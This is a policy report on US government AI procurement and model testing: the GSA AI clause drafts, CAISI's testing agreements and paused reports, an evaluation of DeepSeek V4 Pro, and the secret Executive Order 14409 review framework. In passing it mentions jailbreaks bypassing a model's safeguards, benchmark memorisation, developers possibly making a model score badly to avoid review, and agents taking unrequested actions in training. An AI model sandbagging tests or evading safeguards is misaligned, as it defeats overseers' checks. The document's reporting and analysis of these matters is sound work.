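In April the law firm Bradley (2026) told suppliers that the debate over whether the clause was good policy was "largely over". It expected GSA to add the clause in its next Schedule update and give existing suppliers 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. But on 17 June GSA published a substantially rewritten clause in the Federal Register. GSA said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that the issue was complex and that it wanted feedback before acting. It took comments until 3 August and held listening sessions.

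*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), by lawyers at Jenner & Block, compares the June draft with the March one. GSA released the final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, describe how the final clause differs from the June draft.

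| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The supplier provides or uses any AI in performing the contract | An LLM processes government data, unless it is built into a common product such as a word processor | The government is buying something in which an LLM is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must "maximize the use of" LLMs under US control; incidental foreign components are allowed if they bring no risk of foreign control | Suppliers need not pass foreign-control terms down to open-source components or fully open models |
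| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows the unbiased AI principles | Suppliers must "ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity; the list of principles is gone |
| Other companies involved | The supplier answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
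| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | The supplier pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The change most relevant to the Anthropic dispute came in June, when GSA removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. Agencies would be able to use the AI only for the purposes in the contract or order, and would get only the features the supplier sold commercially. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. In an article on the final clause, Will describes the main changes since June and does not mention either term returning.

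The neutrality requirement first became stricter and then much looser. In June, GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts", which made suppliers fully responsible for whether a model followed the principles. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that technology companies had complained about this. CDT, EFF, EPIC and Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, also made the change one of their main objections. The final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments", but suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request.

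*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions from people who had commented. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who supplied the title, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, but that GSA could do only so much because the executive order still applied. Corynne McSherry of EFF worried that agencies could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which she thought could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said officials might still use the wording on accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a supplier, though they would have less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

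GSA's July session was open to industry associations, companies, academics and individual practitioners, and officials asked for specific suggestions, according to Alston & Bird. One change in GSA's final clause can be linked to Tillipman, who proposed a three-part test for deciding which information about an agency's use of AI deserved protection. The criteria were whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. The final clause contains a new definition with nearly the same criteria. The definition might cover usage logs showing that an agency had suddenly begun asking a chatbot about one country's ports, even if each question was harmless.

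The final clause also matches a comment from Nvidia, which argued that obligations should "follow the data". The clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA may have had other reasons for this change, and several commenters had complained about the earlier version.

A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and that the revised clause reflected this. But GSA has made it difficult to trace the effect of comments. The agency said in *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo through which it issues such changes, that it did not expect to publish marked-up versions, and it encouraged people to use AI tools to compare the texts.

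GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation without first amending it. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in a 6 November update. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is supposed to follow, but GSA has not given a date. By the time rulemaking starts, many suppliers may have signed the clause, and officials may be less willing to reopen it.

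### How much influence commenters had

The GSA case is good evidence that public comments can change the terms on which the government buys AI. The agency removed two of the most contested terms after the first round of comments and much of the neutrality language after the second. Pullin and colleagues thought GSA had visibly addressed the most significant concerns from March. The exact wording in the drafts probably helped, because commenters could point to a phrase and propose another.

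The evidence on testing methods is weaker. The summary of responses on AI agents shows that the testing centre read what people sent, but not that the responses changed how it tests agents. The centre's guides are also voluntary, so even if an outside researcher persuades it to recommend a better method, developers can ignore the recommendation. Unless the centre publishes its evaluations in some detail, outsiders cannot tell whether it follows its own advice.

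Suppliers seem to have gained most from the GSA consultation. Most of the reported changes narrowed their duties or capped their costs, though a few favoured the government, such as its freedom to suspend a model at any time. The civil liberties groups saw progress on the neutrality requirement, but large companies had also opposed that requirement, so the outcome is weak evidence of what such groups can achieve alone. None of the reported changes clearly gave the public more information about how agencies use or test AI.

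Commenters have had much less say over which models the government tests, what it promises developers in return and what happens when a model does badly. Those matters fall under the testing centre's agreements with developers and the White House's unpublished review framework, while the draft guides cover how to run a test. Similarly, commenters on the GSA clause could argue about how to apply the unbiased AI principles, but the president had already decided that agencies must require them.

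The clause has the same gap. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to use undisclosed benchmarks and did not require agencies to follow any published method when running them. The June draft required disclosure to the supplier only if the government cited biased AI as grounds for acting against it. Agencies have a good reason to keep test questions secret, since a supplier could otherwise train its model on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the general method. NIST was asking the public to help improve general testing methods in the same month that GSA released its first draft.

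Without naming a model, officials could consult the public on what level of ability should trigger a test, how long a test may take, and who learns the result. They could reasonably say that they cannot invite comments on every test, because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a month of consultation could delay an urgent evaluation. GSA made a similar distinction when it took comments on a standard clause and left individual orders to contracting officers.

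The Pentagon could also seek public comment on its standard contract terms. It might object that a model's refusal could lead to deaths in a military operation, but would usually only inconvenience a civilian agency. That may justify a different term, but it isn't a reason to avoid seeking comment on one. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy was already public, so consulting on its wording need not have revealed anything secret.

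## Federal testing agreements with AI developers and the halt to published results

The testing centre asks the public how it should test AI models, but it negotiates access to unreleased American models in private. It has published few of its results, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to pause its public reports. Since July it has published three more, all on Chinese models.

### The agreements with developers

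The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to work together. The institute would have access to major new models before and after their release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

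Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its partnerships with both companies but renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson says the two partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" but does not explain what changed.

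On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before and after their public release. NIST did not say how long before release a company must hand over a model, or whether it can decline to submit a particular one.

Developers "frequently" give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and its refusals would keep a tester from finding out. Removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them, but measuring how hard they are to get around requires testing the version that customers will use.

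The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking techniques. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's wording allows this but doesn't commit the centre to doing all or most of its testing there.

Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. NIST said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can presumably ignore the feedback. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the centre could delay or block a release.

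Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. The text would show whether a developer can veto the publication of results, who may keep the test data, and what happens if evaluators find something alarming just before a launch. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the May agreements and called the centre the right body to do this work. This suggests that industry finds the arrangement acceptable, but outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether it favours the companies too much.

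According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed the general description of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website later in May, without explanation. In early December the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of the centre's postings. The list does include an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and one with GSA on evaluating AI that agencies buy, so the centre does not generally leave agreements out. Reporters had already quoted the terms, so the removal did not make them secret, and there is no sign that it ended the agreements.

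### More than 40 evaluations, but few reports

In the May announcement, NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Some later accounts gave this figure as the number of evaluations published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, says the centre had "already published more than 40 model evaluations".

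The centre had published about five reports. As the AI Safety Institute, it released two in late 2024 on joint tests with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, carried out before the models were released. It later published three on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in September 2025 and criticised the models' performance, cost, security and censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model released that November, which the centre judged the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time. The third, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026.

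The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the September 2025 report covered several models and NIST has not explained what it counts as one evaluation. Still, the public has clearly seen only a small part of the work, and no full report on an American model since 2024.

The centre has understandable reasons for this pattern. It can download many Chinese models without signing anything, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence. The AI Action Plan also directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold results once an American model is on sale, and the two 2024 reports show that a developer can agree to publication.

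### What the DeepSeek V4 Pro report let outsiders check

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

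The centre gave the model nine benchmarks in five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The report has scores for three named American models alongside it. Six of the benchmarks, with two of those models, show where the disagreement with DeepSeek came from:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
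| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

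DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly kept up on the first three, which are well-known public tests. It fell far behind on the last three, which DeepSeek had not reported. The centre built PortBench and has not released it, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 set from the general public. Private tests like these can reveal whether a model has effectively memorised the public ones. The results are consistent with memorisation, but DeepSeek V4 Pro may also be worse at these kinds of task.

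The centre combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has an even chance. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

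The centre reported each model's ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take just under 30 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four. The centre got its eight-month figure by plotting the scores of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates.

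An outside researcher could check much of this. The centre described its settings, the software that let the models carry out tasks, and the limits on how much text they could process. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to make sure it was running the model properly. It also admitted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and that it had estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

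The centre also disclosed the limits of its cost comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The centre chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that passed its filters for performance and price. It left out two benchmarks, one because its cost method could not handle the scoring and one because of technical problems.

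The eight-month figure is less reliable than the individual scores. The centre gave all five subjects equal weight, so the one cybersecurity test that DeepSeek V4 Pro took could count for as much as its three mathematics tests together. Giving most of the weight to mathematics and science would give a much smaller gap. The centre said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against choosing benchmarks on which the model did badly, but outsiders cannot verify this. The centre could solve this by publishing the list in advance.

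Private tests require still more trust. Jake Taylor, who is credited with establishing the centre and now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that powerful systems need consistent checks against public benchmarks that people can interpret. But public benchmarks alone would have missed most of the gap the centre found, so a mix of public and private tests seems better. The centre promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would let people criticise the test without seeing the questions.

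Because DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, other testers can examine it without the centre's help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested it using its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. Only the government and the developer could test an unreleased American model this way, so a published report on one would need to explain more than a report on an open-weight model.

### The instruction to stop publishing

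On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order, which the president had signed a week earlier, set up a separate review of frontier models. The centre could continue testing and sharing its results within government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

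According to the Journal, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. No official appears to have explained the decision publicly. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said only that implementing the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that the centre already did, so a dispute over who should control testing may also have contributed to the decision.

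Security is a good reason to withhold some findings, such as working attack code or test questions that reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It could also justify delaying disclosure of a weakness until the developer has fixed it. But it hardly justifies withholding every result. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, for example, contained scores and methods but no instructions for an attack, and hostile governments could test that model themselves.

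The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that the government had to protect infrastructure from hostile states. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

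They could easily refuse that request. Senator Ted Budd set no deadline and did not ask who had given the instruction or why. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), words the request more strongly than the letter does.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports, removing the information about the agreements and replacing two directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 September.

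Khanna was also worried that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan required it to study both. The June instruction can't fully explain that gap, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, published five weeks before it, has no results on censorship.

No reply to either letter appears to be public, and neither Budd nor Khanna could compel one alone.

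### What the centre has published since July

The centre published its next model report on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. The centre found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about seven months old, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The full 21-page report describes the benchmarks, test settings and statistical method.

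Six days later, NIST released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

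The two institutes called the assessment preliminary and noted that the simulated network had no active defenders. They also said they had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report had named the leading American models, but the text of this assessment does not identify which ones are much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

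On 17 September the centre published a third assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, cite it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* alongside their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers have good reason to compare its findings with the government's assessment.

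The centre has also continued to publish guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance is for companies whose AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In November NIST invited comment on the centre's draft guide to uplift studies.

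Reports on Chinese models resumed within six weeks of the news of the pause, so the Associated Press's statement on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Nobody seems to have announced that the instruction was withdrawn or narrowed, and outsiders can't tell whether officials now approve each report before it appears.

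It is also unclear how much information the public lost because of the pause. The centre had previously gone longer without publishing a report, and it was not regularly publishing on American models when the instruction came. The instruction may have stopped reports that were nearly finished, or it may mainly have continued an existing habit of publishing little about those models. A list of completed evaluations, giving only the month and general subject of each, would help settle this without revealing company secrets.

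The AP compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison works for a model that millions of people already use, but not well for an unreleased one.

### Leadership, money and the White House

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and a White House ouster in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director, and there was still no permanent one in early November.

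The centre also got another name in the autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The wording follows the president's preference and doesn't mean that the centre now studies only systems more capable than people. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September 2026, and the centre used its new name in the October guidance.

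According to the AP, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That makes it harder to test several companies' models in the short time before each release and to write up the results for the public. The small budget doesn't explain why officials would stop the centre from releasing reports it had already written.

The AP also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and asked not to be named. The AP did not identify the office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

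Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could set policy for such powerful institutions. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

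Both outcomes are possible, and they could happen together. A small unit inside a measurement agency is easy to ignore, and a direct line to the White House might help it get a dangerous finding to someone able to act. So far there is no public evidence of a larger budget or that anyone has changed a test result. But critics can point out that, before the new arrangement, White House officials had already removed one director and paused the centre's reports, despite the centre's place in the Commerce Department.

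The arrangement could also make records harder to get. If the unnamed office only advises the president, FOIA probably doesn't cover its files, and a requester would have to ask NIST for its copies of correspondence with the office. NIST might withhold some of those under Exemption 5.

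## The unpublished White House framework and the lawsuit for its text

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a separate review of the most capable AI models, led mainly by security agencies. White House officials told the testing centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Officials finished a framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline and went through it with AI companies, but they have not published it. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had requested the text under FOIA, sued in September. At the end of October the government withheld every record it had found.

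### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has five sections. Section 1 states its purpose. Most of section 2 deals with defending government networks, and section 4 makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for federal prosecutors. Section 5 includes a standard disclaimer that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider can't sue officials just for failing to follow it.

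The reviews come from section 3. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

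Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed "with AI developers". The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government early access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose trusted partners. These are organisations that may use the model before its general release. A bank or an electricity company, for example, could use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals had access to it.

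The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's 30 days would fall in September. The order does not specify how long the partners' head start lasts or what happens if reviewers find something alarming.

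The White House had considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, AI companies had argued that mandatory testing would slow innovation and put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. Section 3(c) partly addresses that concern by specifying that section 3 does not authorise the creation of a mandatory licence for new models.

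The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. Because the order focuses on hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen might not count as covered.

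Outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies because it is classified. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define the models their laws cover by the computing power involved, and those figures are public. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a threshold based on tested abilities could be more accurate. But with a classified threshold, a developer has to ask the government whether its model meets it.

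### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury to work with other agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If several companies use AI to search the same software, they may all report the same flaw, and the software's maintainers may not know which of hundreds of reports to handle first. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm that the flaws are real, set priorities and help distribute fixes.

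The White House announced the programme on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports. The announcement did not name any participating company, describe the terms of participation or identify a legal authority for it, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire. When Protect Democracy sued, the protections were due to end on 30 September. The Senate had passed a stopgap extension to 11 December, and the House had put a ten-year extension in its defence bill. Congress was deciding whether to renew the law while there was no public information about how one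 of the main programmes relying on it worked.

### The June directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, gives this account in a letter from five Democratic senators. The senators wrote that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

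Protect Democracy says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, under an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The two sides then negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all restrictions. Justin Hendrix, editor of the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, says in a statement supporting the lawsuit that the group consisted of about 100 organisations named in an unpublished annex (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026).

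Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. No public order required it to. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

Critics cite these events as evidence that "voluntary" review is backed by the threat of government action. The directive did not come from Executive Order 14409, and officials had not yet written the framework, so Commerce was not punishing Anthropic for refusing to take part. But section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it does not stop them from using export controls against a company that declines to take part. Any developer deciding whether to submit a model now knows that officials can act within hours. The article on Mondaq concluded that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk damage to its reputation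 and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened a company with export controls for declining a review. The senators asked related questions about what legal authority officials relied on when they asked a developer to change a model, including when a penalty was possible, and how officials recorded such requests.

### Who saw the framework and what leaked

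The White House consulted industry before and after the president signed the order. In late April, its Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) met technology and cybersecurity companies and, separately, trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026).

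On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete and that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than those three. The official would not describe the framework's contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes the official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

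The next day officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending, and other reports add Google. Reports differ on attendance by smaller companies. Forlini's sources said a variety of them came, while a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, since there was more than one meeting that day.

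The White House told the companies it would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that this left researchers, policymakers and American allies guessing, and that nobody outside knew whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

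- A covered frontier model is a closed-source one, meaning that the developer keeps control of it, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
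- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Nolan took the limit on employees to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some access to their model while the government examined it. This could matter a great deal because companies often use their most capable models internally for some time before release, and outside rules rarely cover that use. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell how strict the limit is.

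The exclusion of open models is also hard to assess. It spares developers of open models a possible delay, and the government could not withdraw an open model after release. But it also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, and Nolan reported a fear that customers would come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". A day after the briefing, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might extend the framework to open models.

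### The objections

On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which published the letter, led the effort with the Center for Democracy & Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The organisations accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but said the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

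The groups wanted officials to develop the framework transparently as well as publish it. The order had called for consultation with developers only, and there is no sign that officials asked civil society groups, independent researchers or the public for their views. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, complained in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public could not see who was shaping the framework or judge whether the benchmarks were any good.

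Protect Democracy also objects that the government has not named a statute that authorises the framework or GOLD EAGLE. In the order, the president cites only his authority under the Constitution and "the laws of the United States". That may be enough for a truly voluntary programme, since agencies can generally accept help that companies offer. Officials would need a clearer legal basis to stop a developer from releasing a model or to decide which of its customers may use it. The leaked details do not show whether the framework gives officials either power.

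The coalition warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could distort the market and entrench their models. Companies that helped edit the draft could shape requirements to fit their own release schedules and security systems. A smaller developer doesn't know whether its next model might qualify, or what a review would cost. Secrecy could also weaken the programme by discouraging participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them.

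Choosing trusted partners makes favouritism possible. A cybersecurity company that got a powerful model a month early could improve its products before its rivals had access. Hendrix's publication wanted to investigate whether government insiders or benefactors had received special treatment. He said journalists had no way to find out, and that he was not claiming it had happened. Protect Democracy is more suspicious, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) cites the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how customers could use their technology.

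In their letter of 4 August, the five senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, also objected and asked six senior officials to answer nine questions within 30 days. They asked for the standards for judging a model a security risk, the legal authorities, and the process by which a company could submit evidence or appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have protected secrets while making the general rules public.

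The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, whom Gioino interviewed, thought the Chinese models' main attractions were lower prices and the freedom to adapt them, though he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse.

In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had written to officials about industry's influence on the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

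Critics disagree about whether the framework regulates too much or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Publishing the framework would help show who was closer to right about how demanding it is.

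### Which parts secrecy can protect

The White House declined to comment when Axios reported that it would keep the framework private, and officials have said little publicly to justify the secrecy. The order, the government's legal claims and wider debates about testing suggest four arguments for it. Some justify keeping the benchmark secret but give much weaker support for withholding the procedure.

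A voluntary programme can affect people who never agreed to it. If the government and a developer agree that one hospital may use a model a month before another, the second hospital has not consented to the delay. Officials can argue that the public has less need to see the programme's terms because it imposes nothing on the public. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the lack of a formal rulemaking, which the law requires only for binding rules, but it doesn't address effects on outsiders. The argument also gets weaker the more pressure companies are under to take part.

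Developers can game published tests by training a model on the questions. In a security review, a developer might want its model to score badly, to avoid being covered. Both risks are good reasons to protect the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. But knowing that a review lasts 30 days does not help a developer game it. Officials have already shown the procedure to the leading developers, who are best placed to exploit any loophole in it.

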